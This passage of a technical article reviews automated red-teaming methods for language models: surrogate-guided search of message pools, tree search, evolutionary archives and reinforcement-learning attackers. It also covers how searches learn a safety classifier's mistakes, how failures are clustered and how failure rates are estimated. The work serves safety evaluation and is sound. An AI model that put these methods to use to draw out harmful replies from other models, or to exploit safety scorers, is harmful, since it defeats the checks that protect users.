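The search found 2.7 to 2.8 times as many failures as random choice on StrategyQA and at least four times as many on GSM8K. Diversity (a combination of the spread over topics and the distances between embeddings) was a little lower. Some loss is to be expected because the selection rule had no diversity penalty.

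This is encouraging because a budget of 100 is very small and the scores were only right or wrong. But ProEval can also learn from other models' results, and Huang, Zeng and colleagues found that questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. A tester could use this without a surrogate by ranking questions by how many other models got them wrong. That would be equivalent to sorting by input score, but the comparison on fixed pools has random choice as its only baseline.

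Another of their experiments better isolates the surrogate's contribution. Gemini 3 Pro wrote new questions from examples, and only the choice of examples varied, not the instructions. With random examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 22.3 per cent of the StrategyQA-style questions and 6.3 per cent of the mathematics problems. With examples chosen by the surrogate, those rates rose to 40.3 and 27.7 per cent.

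GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the most recent model targeted in ProEval's failure search. The version of ProEval that also chooses topics, with tuned embeddings, had hit rates against GPT-5 of 18.9 per cent on StrategyQA-style questions and 16.8 per cent on mathematics, compared with 5.1 and 3.2 per cent for unguided generation. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the rates were 24.6 and 20.4 per cent, compared with 8.3 and 5.4 per cent.

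Huang, Zeng and colleagues say that their methods beat unguided generation on all five target models, but their table has an exception. On StrategyQA-style questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the topic-choosing version with fixed embeddings had a hit rate of 26.0 per cent, compared with 30.3 per cent for unguided generation. The unguided rate is surprisingly high, since the same questions-only approach had a hit rate of 20.5 per cent against the much weaker Gemma 3. Replacing Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5 as the writer halved the unguided rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 15.1 per cent. Differences of a few points in these experiments are therefore not very informative.

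There appears to be no published test of surrogate-guided failure search on the frontier models of autumn 2026. The gains on GPT-5 suggest that the approach can still work when failures are rare, but those failures were wrong answers to newly generated questions. Selecting from a pool of user messages to find harmful replies, as BRT does, remains untested on such models.

Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested a related approach on other language models in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*. Learning which instructions to give an attacking model produced more successes, and more varied ones, than combining instructions at random. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) reports that a Gaussian process search deteriorated at 170 evaluations in a driving simulator, and attributes this to poor scaling. That explanation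 seems incomplete, because BRT fits its surrogate to as many as 1,000 results in every round.

### Tree search, archives and reinforcement learning

Other search methods need different resources and produce different kinds of output, which may matter more than hit rates when a tester chooses a method.

| Method | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| BRT | A pool of messages, embeddings and a scorer, preferably with graded scores | A list of failure cases with limited word overlap |
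| Tree search | A strong generator and questions with checkable answers | Failure cases grouped into described failure modes |
| Evolutionary archive | Categories chosen in advance and many tests | The best failure found in each category |
| Reinforcement learning | An attacking model to train, and many replies from the target | A model that writes new test inputs |

PROBELLM, the tree search by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, starts from benchmark questions and develops each new question from an earlier one. It favours branches that have produced failures or have rarely been explored. Some steps look for a new topic, while others slightly change a known question. The generator can search the web and run code to check its answers.

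With GPT-5.2 as the generator, 31 to 90 per cent of the questions caused a failure, depending on the benchmark and which of 12 models was the target. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 71 to 90 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 36 to 46 per cent. These rates are not comparable with BRT's, because models answer hard questions wrongly much more often than they reply offensively to casual ones.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues compared PROBELLM with two earlier methods, AutoDetect and PAIR, on Llama-3.1-8B. On programming problems, 90 per cent of PROBELLM's questions caused a failure, compared with 46 per cent for AutoDetect and 38 per cent for PAIR. PAIR's reported final success rate on the same problems was 95 per cent. PAIR keeps revising a prompt, so this figure probably counts a problem as a success if any version of the prompt causes a failure. Many published "attack success rates" count successes per goal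 in this way, and they can be far higher than the share of individual queries that succeed.

PROBELLM's main advantage is its grouping of failures. For Llama-3.1-8B, existing benchmarks and PROBELLM each supplied about 240 failures that the program could cluster. The benchmark failures formed four clusters, while PROBELLM's formed 19. The search cost about 5 to 10 cents per question on average, depending on the benchmark and the type of step, so 20,000 questions would cost roughly $1,000 to $2,000. BRT(s) has no generator to pay for, but it leaves the tester to sort thousands of failures.

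Evolutionary archives of prompts use the earlier idea of keeping the best find in each category. Rainbow Teaming (2024) is the best-known example. Huang, Zeng and colleagues call it "highly sample-inefficient", which is plausible for a method that learns by varying and testing prompts without a surrogate. This is their judgement, since they did not include it in their experiments.

Reinforcement learning takes more preparation but leaves the tester with an attacking model that can keep writing test inputs. To stop that model from settling on a few easy kinds of failure, *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) periodically fine-tunes the target to refuse the prompts that have already worked, which removes the reward for repeating them. It then resets the attacking model to its starting point to search for the remaining failures.

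The method requires fine-tuning the target, so it would not work through an ordinary query interface. The targets were four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The method added only 6 per cent to the computation of GFlowNet training, an existing approach that teaches the attacking model to sample many high-reward prompts instead of just the best one.

Yun and colleagues also measured variety in a more practical way than word overlap. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a target on each method's prompts, then attacked each copy with the other method's prompts. Active Attacks prompts succeeded 31.28 per cent of the time against the copy trained on GFlowNet prompts, while GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07 per cent of the time against the copy trained on Active Attacks prompts. The Active Attacks prompts had therefore covered nearly everything that the GFlowNet prompts could exploit, but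 not the other way round. A tester could compare BRT with a generation method in the same way, given a list of failures from each and a target that can be fine-tuned.

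## What the discovered failures measure

A run produces a list of failure cases and a hit rate. Some entries may be harmless replies that the scorer misjudged, and many of the rest may have the same cause. The hit rate depends on the search as well as the target model, so it doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

### How many failures people confirmed

Lee and colleagues compared their classifier with human judgement on the ConvAI2 pool, with BlenderBot-3B as the target. For each of three methods, they drew 500 of the 20,000 test inputs at random. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, voted on whether the message and reply together were offensive. An input counted as a failure if at least two said yes. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published counts.

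| | Few-shot generation | Fine-tuned generation | BRT(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures according to the classifier | 55 | 89 | 224 |
| Failures according to people | 48 | 48 | 186 |
| Failures according to both | 21 | 25 | 131 |
| Share of the classifier's failures that people confirmed | 38.2% | 28.1% | 58.5% |
| Share of people's failures that the classifier caught | 44% | 52% | 70% |
| Share of harmless inputs that the classifier flagged | 7.5% | 14.2% | 29.6% |

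For BRT(e), 93 of the classifier's 224 failures were false alarms, and the classifier missed 55 failures that people saw. If the same proportions hold for the whole run, about 5,100 of the 8,800 reported failures were real, and about 2,200 more were among the inputs that passed. The two kinds of error partly cancel in the total (7,400 real failures against 8,800 reported), but about two-fifths of the listed failures are false alarms and nearly a third of the real ones are missing.

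BRT(e) compares better with other methods when humans judge the failures than when the classifier does. In these samples, it found 2.5 times as many failures as fine-tuned generation by the classifier's count and 3.9 times as many by the human count.

Lee and colleagues were concerned that a search for high scores might exploit the classifier's weaknesses. They conclude that this was not a severe problem on ConvAI2, because people confirmed a larger share of BRT(e)'s failures than of the baselines' failures. But that share also depends on how many real failures a sample contains, and BRT(e)'s sample contained almost four times as many. The last row of the table does not have this problem, because it covers only inputs that people judged harmless. The classifier flagged 29.6 per cent of these for BRT(e), two to four times the rate for the baselines. This suggests that the search did favour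 inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Another possible reason for the higher rate is that BRT(e) tests more messages on sensitive subjects, where offensiveness is harder to judge.

The samples are small, so the confirmed share could plausibly be between 52 and 65 per cent for BRT(e) and between 25 and 51 per cent for few-shot generation. The human votes are also an imperfect standard. Workers judged the whole exchange, so they may have voted yes because of an offensive message even when the reply was harmless. Some cases are subjective. In one exchange that Lee and colleagues list as a success for BRT(e), the user asks what their spouse thinks of something, and the chatbot replies that he "probably thinks you are a little crazy".

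### How a search learns the scorer's mistakes

Classifiers used as scorers tend to repeat their mistakes, and the surrogate can learn to predict those mistakes. A classifier might flag every reply that mentions a gun, including replies about hunting trips. Messages about hunting have similar embeddings, so after a few false alarms the surrogate predicts high scores for the other hunting messages, just as it would for real failures. The surrogate could learn very little from random mistakes, because the false alarms would be scattered across the pool.

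Suppose a pool contains 1,000 real failures on many subjects and 1,000 false alarms, all about hunting. Under random selection, half of the recorded failures would be real. A guided search might find 80 per cent of the false alarms, because they lie close together, and 30 per cent of the real failures. Only 27 per cent of its recorded failures would be real. The overlap penalty would steer the search away from some of the hunting questions, but also away from any real failure that shared their wording.

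When the scorer misses a type of failure, the search moves away from the inputs that cause it. For example, if the scorer never detects bad medical advice given in a polite tone, the surrogate predicts that health questions are safe, and the search stops testing them. Checking a sample of the tested inputs will then reveal few of these failures. To find them, people have to review replies to messages drawn at random from the whole pool.

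Testers now often use a language model as the scorer, and its reliability depends heavily on the task. In PROBELLM, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 compare each answer with a reference answer. Five annotators, all computer science students, reviewed a sample of its verdicts and agreed with every one. Comparing an answer with a known solution is much easier than deciding whether a reply is offensive, so this agreement is only weak evidence that language models can reliably judge harmful replies. Huang and colleagues limited their method to questions with definite answers partly to make the verdicts reliable, and left open-ended questions to future work.

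The reference answers were less reliable than the judge. On average, the annotators rated 93.6 per cent of them correct. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 36 per cent of the questions that PROBELLM developed from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. If 6.4 per cent of those questions had wrong references, these errors could account for up to 18 per cent of the failures. For Llama-3.1-8B, which failed 86 per cent of its questions, the limit is about 7 per cent. Wrong references can therefore account for a larger share of the failures when the target model is stronger.

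### Correcting for scorer errors

Raising the failure threshold removes some false alarms but also misses more real failures. A second scorer can remove false alarms without changing the search. Suppose it confirms 80 per cent of real failures and 20 per cent of false alarms, and its mistakes are independent of the first scorer's. Applied to BRT(e)'s 224 recorded failures, it would keep about 105 of the 131 real ones and 19 of the 93 false ones. The share of real failures would rise from 58 to 85 per cent, but about 26 real failures would be discarded.

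A second scorer helps less if it makes similar mistakes to the first, which is likely if both learned from the same data. It also seems wise to use the second scorer only after the search has finished, because the surrogate would learn that scorer's mistakes too if its scores guided the search.

Lee and colleagues suggest having people score replies, either instead of the classifier or alongside it. With three votes per input, a full run would need 60,000 votes. A design with fewer votes would have people score two of the ten inputs in each batch, and fit a second Gaussian process to the human score minus the classifier's score. If people gave a reply about hunting −0.8 and the classifier gave it 0.6, the difference would be −1.4. With a prior mean of 0 and no noise, this would lower the predicted score of another hunting message, with a correlation of 0.9 to the first, by 1.26. Unlike a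 higher threshold, this correction can also raise predictions where the classifier is too lenient.

They also suggest making the classifier more robust through adversarial training, or adding a detector for inputs that exploit it. They tested none of these remedies.

### Different words, same fault

Self-BLEU compares only the wording of test inputs. The questions "What would you do if you were invisible?" and "How might someone behave when nobody can see them?" share only a question mark, so Self-BLEU rates them as almost completely different, although a chatbot may well fail on both for the same reason. It can also rate two questions as similar when they expose different faults. Replacing "invisible" with "rich" in the first question leaves an overlap of 0.82, but the original might draw a reply about spying on people and the new version a reply that insults the poor. The overlap penalty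 would then make the search less likely to test a question that exposes a new fault.

Embedding distance identifies paraphrases better, but an embedding of the input alone mostly reflects its topic. Huang and colleagues point out that clustering such embeddings can group separate faults together when they occur in the same subject. For example, a model might get one tax question wrong because it doesn't know a rule and another because it makes an arithmetic mistake. The same arithmetic mistake might also appear in chemistry questions, which would be far from the tax questions in the embedding space.

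PROBELLM therefore combines each question and a description of the model's error in a single embedding. GPT-5.2 writes the description by comparing the model's answer with the reference. The table shows how the three measures would treat two pairs of failures.

| Measure | Two paraphrases that expose one fault | Two faults on one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap between inputs | Often looks varied | Depends on the wording |
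| Distance between input embeddings | Looks similar | Often looks similar |
| Distance between embeddings of input and error | Looks similar | More likely to look varied |

A red team could apply the same approach to harmful replies by describing the harm in each one. This would take about one extra language model call per failure, or 8,800 calls for BRT(e)'s failures on ConvAI2, but none of these calls would go to the target model. The embeddings of these descriptions could also be used with the Vendi score or a minimum distance rule. The search could not use this measure to rank untested messages, because each description requires a reply.

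### Sorting failures into modes

PROBELLM groups these embeddings with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and labels isolated points as noise. A language model then describes the failure mode in each cluster, using a few failures from the centre, a few from the edge and, for each failure at the edge, the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. The correctly answered questions help show the limits of the failure mode, so that the description isn't too broad.

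In one failure mode that Huang and colleagues describe, the model was designing a database. It created a separate table for authors, as good design required, but also left the author's name in the table of books, which brought back the duplication it had been told to avoid. In another, one small error in a chain of 32-bit arithmetic carried through every later step. Either description would be far more useful to a developer than a list of wrong answers.

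PROBELLM's clusters were finer than those from existing benchmarks. As with Llama-3.1-8B, its failures formed more clusters than the benchmarks' did: 10 compared with four for DeepSeek-V3.2, 11 compared with two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 18 compared with six for Ministral-14B. The number of failures found doesn't fully explain this, because for Claude 3.5 Sonnet PROBELLM had fewer failures in clusters than the benchmarks, about 150 compared with 228.

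Annotators who saw four failures from one cluster and one from another picked out the odd one 93 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. They rated the written descriptions between 4.3 and 4.5 out of 5 on average for faithfulness, specificity and usefulness.

The number of clusters is harder to interpret because it depends on the settings of HDBSCAN. Huang and colleagues tried five minimum cluster sizes and five values of a second density setting. Pairs of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination of settings did so, on average, under 55 to 82 per cent of the combinations, depending on the target model. They consider this largely stable, although at the lower end such pairs did not share a cluster under almost half of the combinations, on average.

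Cluster counts also tend to rise with the number of failures. Across the 12 target models, the correlation between the number of clusters and the error rate was 0.86. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that weaker models fail in more ways, but every model answered the same number of questions, so the weaker ones also had more failures to cluster. GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average error rate of 75 per cent and 16 clusters, compared with 29 per cent and five for GPT-5.2. If both answered 100 questions from each of four benchmarks, that is roughly one cluster per 19 failures for GPT-3.5 Turbo and one per 23 for GPT-5.2. The drop from 16 clusters to five could therefore be mostly due to fewer failures. Counting clusters in equal-sized random samples of failures would be fairer, just as BRT measures overlap in subsets of 100.

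HDBSCAN labelled 37 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's failures and half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's as noise, meaning that they fit no cluster. The shares were higher for the failures that AutoDetect (61 per cent) and PAIR (77 per cent) found on Llama-3.1-8B. A serious fault that the search found only once or twice would also count as noise, so these cases are worth reading before they are discarded.

### Limited credit for each mode

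With a cap of 20 cases per mode, a search that finds 90 cases of one mode and 10 of another scores 20 + 10 = 30 under PROBELLM's objective. A search that finds 20 cases of each of five modes scores 100, although both searches found 100 failures. A search still scores higher for collecting several examples of each mode, up to the cap, and these examples help to show that the pattern is real.

The score depends on how the failures are clustered. If the algorithm splits the mode with 90 cases into five clusters of 18, the first search's score rises from 30 to 100 without any new failures. Testers who compare searches by this score should therefore cluster the failures from all the searches together, and check whether the ranking changes under different clustering settings.

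Training on the failures is a more practical test of whether they are varied. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a mixture of questions the models had got wrong and right. Performance on other error-prone questions improved as the training set grew to between 150 and 200 examples. After that the gains diminished, and performance dropped slightly at larger sizes, while scores on the general benchmarks stayed stable. Huang and colleagues suggest that the extra failures were redundant and taught the models narrow patterns. If so, a few hundred well-chosen failures may be more useful to a developer than several thousand similar ones.

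### Different answers to one message

BRT measures diversity across test inputs, not across the model's replies. A thousand different questions would count as diverse even if they all produced the same insult. A model that samples its replies can also fail in several ways on a single message, and the measure does not capture this variety.

Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, studied this second kind of variety by keeping the request fixed and sampling many answers. If each answer has an independent chance $\rho$ of being unsafe, the chance that at least one of $N$ answers is unsafe is

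$$1-(1-\rho)^N.$$

A single pass is weak evidence that a message is safe. If each answer to the message has a 1 per cent chance of being a failure, a tester who reads one answer will almost certainly record a pass. Reading 64 answers raises the chance of seeing a failure to 47 per cent.

The experiments tested four open models on requests from four collections of deliberately harmful prompts. With ordinary sampling, at least one of 16 answers was unsafe for 45 per cent of the requests on average, and at least one of 64 for 70 per cent. If every request had the same chance of an unsafe answer, the 45 per cent figure would imply a chance of 3.7 per cent per answer, and 64 answers would include an unsafe one for 91 per cent of the requests. The observed figure was lower because the chance varied widely between requests and models. Some requests often produced unsafe answers, while others did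 so too rarely for 64 answers to include one.

Hajra and colleagues also tested a method that selects answers for variety. With 16 answers, it found at least one failure for 83 per cent of the requests, and with 64 answers, it found at least one for 96 per cent. The method did not use a safety judge to decide which answers to pursue. The researchers point out that a judge would introduce its own biases and could hide failures that it misses.

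The variety of the unsafe answers was compared using nine measures, including word overlap and the distance between embeddings. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, all nine ranked the three sampling methods in the same order on all four collections, but the size of the difference depended heavily on the measure. On one collection, the overlap in single words fell from 0.76 under ordinary sampling to 0.71 under the new method, which looks minor, while the average cosine distance rose from 0.22 to 0.36. The new method selects answers by the distance between embeddings, so a measure based on distance may favour it.

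Varied answers were also more useful for safety training. Attacks succeeded 24 per cent of the time after training on the unsafe answers that the new method had found, compared with 36 per cent after training on failures from ordinary sampling.

A tester could combine both kinds of variety by using BRT to find different messages and then sampling several replies to each recorded failure. Ten replies to each of 8,800 failures would take 88,000 calls, so sampling replies for only a few examples from each cluster would be more practical. The repeated replies would show how often each message causes a failure and whether the model always fails in the same way.

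### Why a hit rate is not a failure rate

On the ConvAI2 pool, BRT(e) had a hit rate of 44.0 per cent, but the chatbot failed on only 1.1 per cent of random messages. The hit rate measures how well the search finds failures, and only the rate on random messages estimates how often the chatbot fails on messages from the pool.

In surveys, statisticians can correct for oversampling a group by giving its members less weight. The same correction would work here if the tester knew the chance $\pi_i$ that the search would test message $i$. In a pool of $P$ messages, the estimated failure rate would be

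$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i \in T}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $T$ is the set of tested messages and $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. A message with a 1 in 50 chance of being tested stands for 50 messages like it.

BRT can't supply these chances. Given the results so far, it always tests the messages that its ranking and batch rule select, so each of them has a chance of 1 and every other message has a chance of 0. Weighting can't correct for messages that had no chance of selection. The 50 random inputs at the start make the run as a whole partly random, but to work out $\pi_i$ the tester would have to repeat the search from a great many different starts. Those 50 inputs are also far too small a sample to give a useful estimate on their own. If 0.8 per cent of the pool fails, an estimate from 50 messages has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points, which is larger than the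 rate.

### Random selection with known probabilities

*Active testing* solves this problem by drawing each test input at random, with higher probabilities for inputs that are likely to be informative. The program records the probability of each draw and uses it to correct the estimate. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* uses the estimator

$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\, y_m, \qquad v_m = 1 + \frac{P-M}{P-m}\left(\frac{1}{(P-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right),$$

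where $M$ is the number of tests, $y_m$ is the result of the $m$-th test and $q_m$ is the probability with which the program drew that input from those remaining. If every remaining input is equally likely, $q_m = 1/(P-m+1)$ and the weight $v_m$ is 1. In a large pool, an input whose probability was ten times that level has a weight of about 0.1. If the program tests the whole pool, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is the plain average.

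Suppose a surrogate has marked 1,000 messages in a pool of 10,000 as risky. Of these, 200 fail, as do 90 of the other 9,000, so the true failure rate is 2.9 per cent. A tester sends 200 messages, and each draw is equally likely to come from either group. The tester can expect about 20 failures from the risky group and one from the other group, which is a hit rate of 10.5 per cent. The risky messages make up a tenth of the pool but half of the draws, so each has a weight of about 0.2, and each of the others has a weight of 1.8. The corrected estimate is (20 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.8) / 200 = 2.9 per cent.

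In this example, simple random testing with the same number of queries would also give the right failure rate on average, but it would find only about six failures. Its standard error would be 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for the weighted method.

When estimating an average loss by random sampling, the best probability of drawing each input is proportional to its expected loss. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the program draws each message in proportion to its chance of causing a failure. Similar messages are therefore useful for both measuring the failure rate and finding failures, as long as the program draws them at random.

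The main danger is a failure that the surrogate predicted was very unlikely. If a message was a fiftieth as likely to be selected as it would be under uniform selection, its weight is about 50. In a run of 200 tests, that one failure would add 25 percentage points to the estimate. A tester can limit this effect by making one draw in ten uniformly from the whole pool, which keeps every weight to about 10 or less.

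To work this way, BRT would have to replace its shortlist and batch rule with random draws, for example in proportion to the surrogate's predicted chance of failure. It could keep the overlap penalty as long as the penalty never reduced a message's chance of being drawn to zero. The search would find fewer failures than one that always tests the top-ranked messages, so a tester who needs only examples has little reason to switch.

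### Results on language models

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* reports experiments with Llama 2 models of 7 and 70 billion parameters on four text classification datasets. The surrogate was also a language model. Its prompt contained a few labelled examples, and it received no further training. This avoids the repeated fitting that had made earlier versions of active testing too computationally demanding for large models.

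The squared error of the estimate was a median of 32 per cent lower than with random testing, across the datasets, target models, surrogates and budgets of up to 400 labels. A tester would need about 47 per cent more random tests to get the same improvement. This gain is useful but much smaller than BRT's gains in hit rate, because estimating a rate also requires tests in the parts of the pool where failures are rare.

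The standard version computes the target model's prediction for every input in the pool and reduces only the number of labels needed. That would be little help in red teaming, where calls to the target model are the main expense. The paper also describes a version that uses the surrogate's uncertainty to choose inputs and runs the target model only on those.

The method did badly only when the 70-billion-parameter model was both surrogate and target on a dataset of film reviews. The paper attributes this to a large number of wrong labels in the dataset. The surrogate was probably confident about the mislabelled reviews, which gave them a low probability of being drawn and a large weight if they were drawn. A red team's scorer could cause the same problem by raising a false alarm in a part of the pool that the surrogate predicts is safe.

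A tester normally runs the method only once and needs to know how far to trust the result. The paper estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the weighted results of the run. Its nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 88 per cent of the time, so they are slightly too narrow but still informative.

### Averaging the surrogate's predictions

There is another way to estimate the rate that does allow the program to test the top-ranked input every time. After the search, the tester averages the surrogate's predictions over the whole pool. With a Gaussian process, the estimated failure rate would be

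$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i}{s_i}\right),$$

where $\mu_i$ and $s_i$ are the predicted score and standard deviation for message $i$. This costs no further queries, so a tester could calculate it at the end of any BRT run.

The estimate relies entirely on the surrogate. On the Bloom pool, where 0.8 per cent of messages fail, the estimate would more than double if the predictions were one percentage point too high on average. BRT's surrogate is unlikely to be accurate to within one point, because it uses at most 1,000 results and the search concentrates on messages with high predicted scores. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* prefers weighted random draws for a similar reason. With that method, a crude surrogate makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

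### Which messages the rate describes

Even an unbiased estimate of the failure rate applies only to the pool being tested. BlenderBot-3B's failure rate on random messages ranged from 0.8 to 25.2 per cent across the five pools, and none of these figures is the rate that ordinary users would have experienced. To estimate that rate, a tester needs a pool of real user messages, or at least a reasonable idea of how common each kind of message is, in order to give common kinds more weight.

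Scorer errors also affect a low failure rate much more than a high one. If a scorer catches a share $c$ of real failures and flags a share $a$ of harmless replies, the true rate is

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{obs}}-a}{c-a},$$

where $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the rate it reports. Suppose it reports 1.1 per cent and catches 70 per cent of real failures. If it flags 0.5 per cent of harmless replies, the true rate is about 0.86 per cent. If it flags 1 per cent of them, the true rate is only about 0.14 per cent. A tester would have to check thousands of harmless replies by hand to tell these two cases apart.

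Random testing can at best set an upper limit on the rate of very rare failures. If 20,000 random messages produce no failures, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 0.015 per cent. At that rate, a service that sends ten million replies a day could produce up to 1,500 failures. A guided search of the same size might find some of these failures, but the tester could not use its results to estimate how common they are without knowing how likely the search was to select each message.
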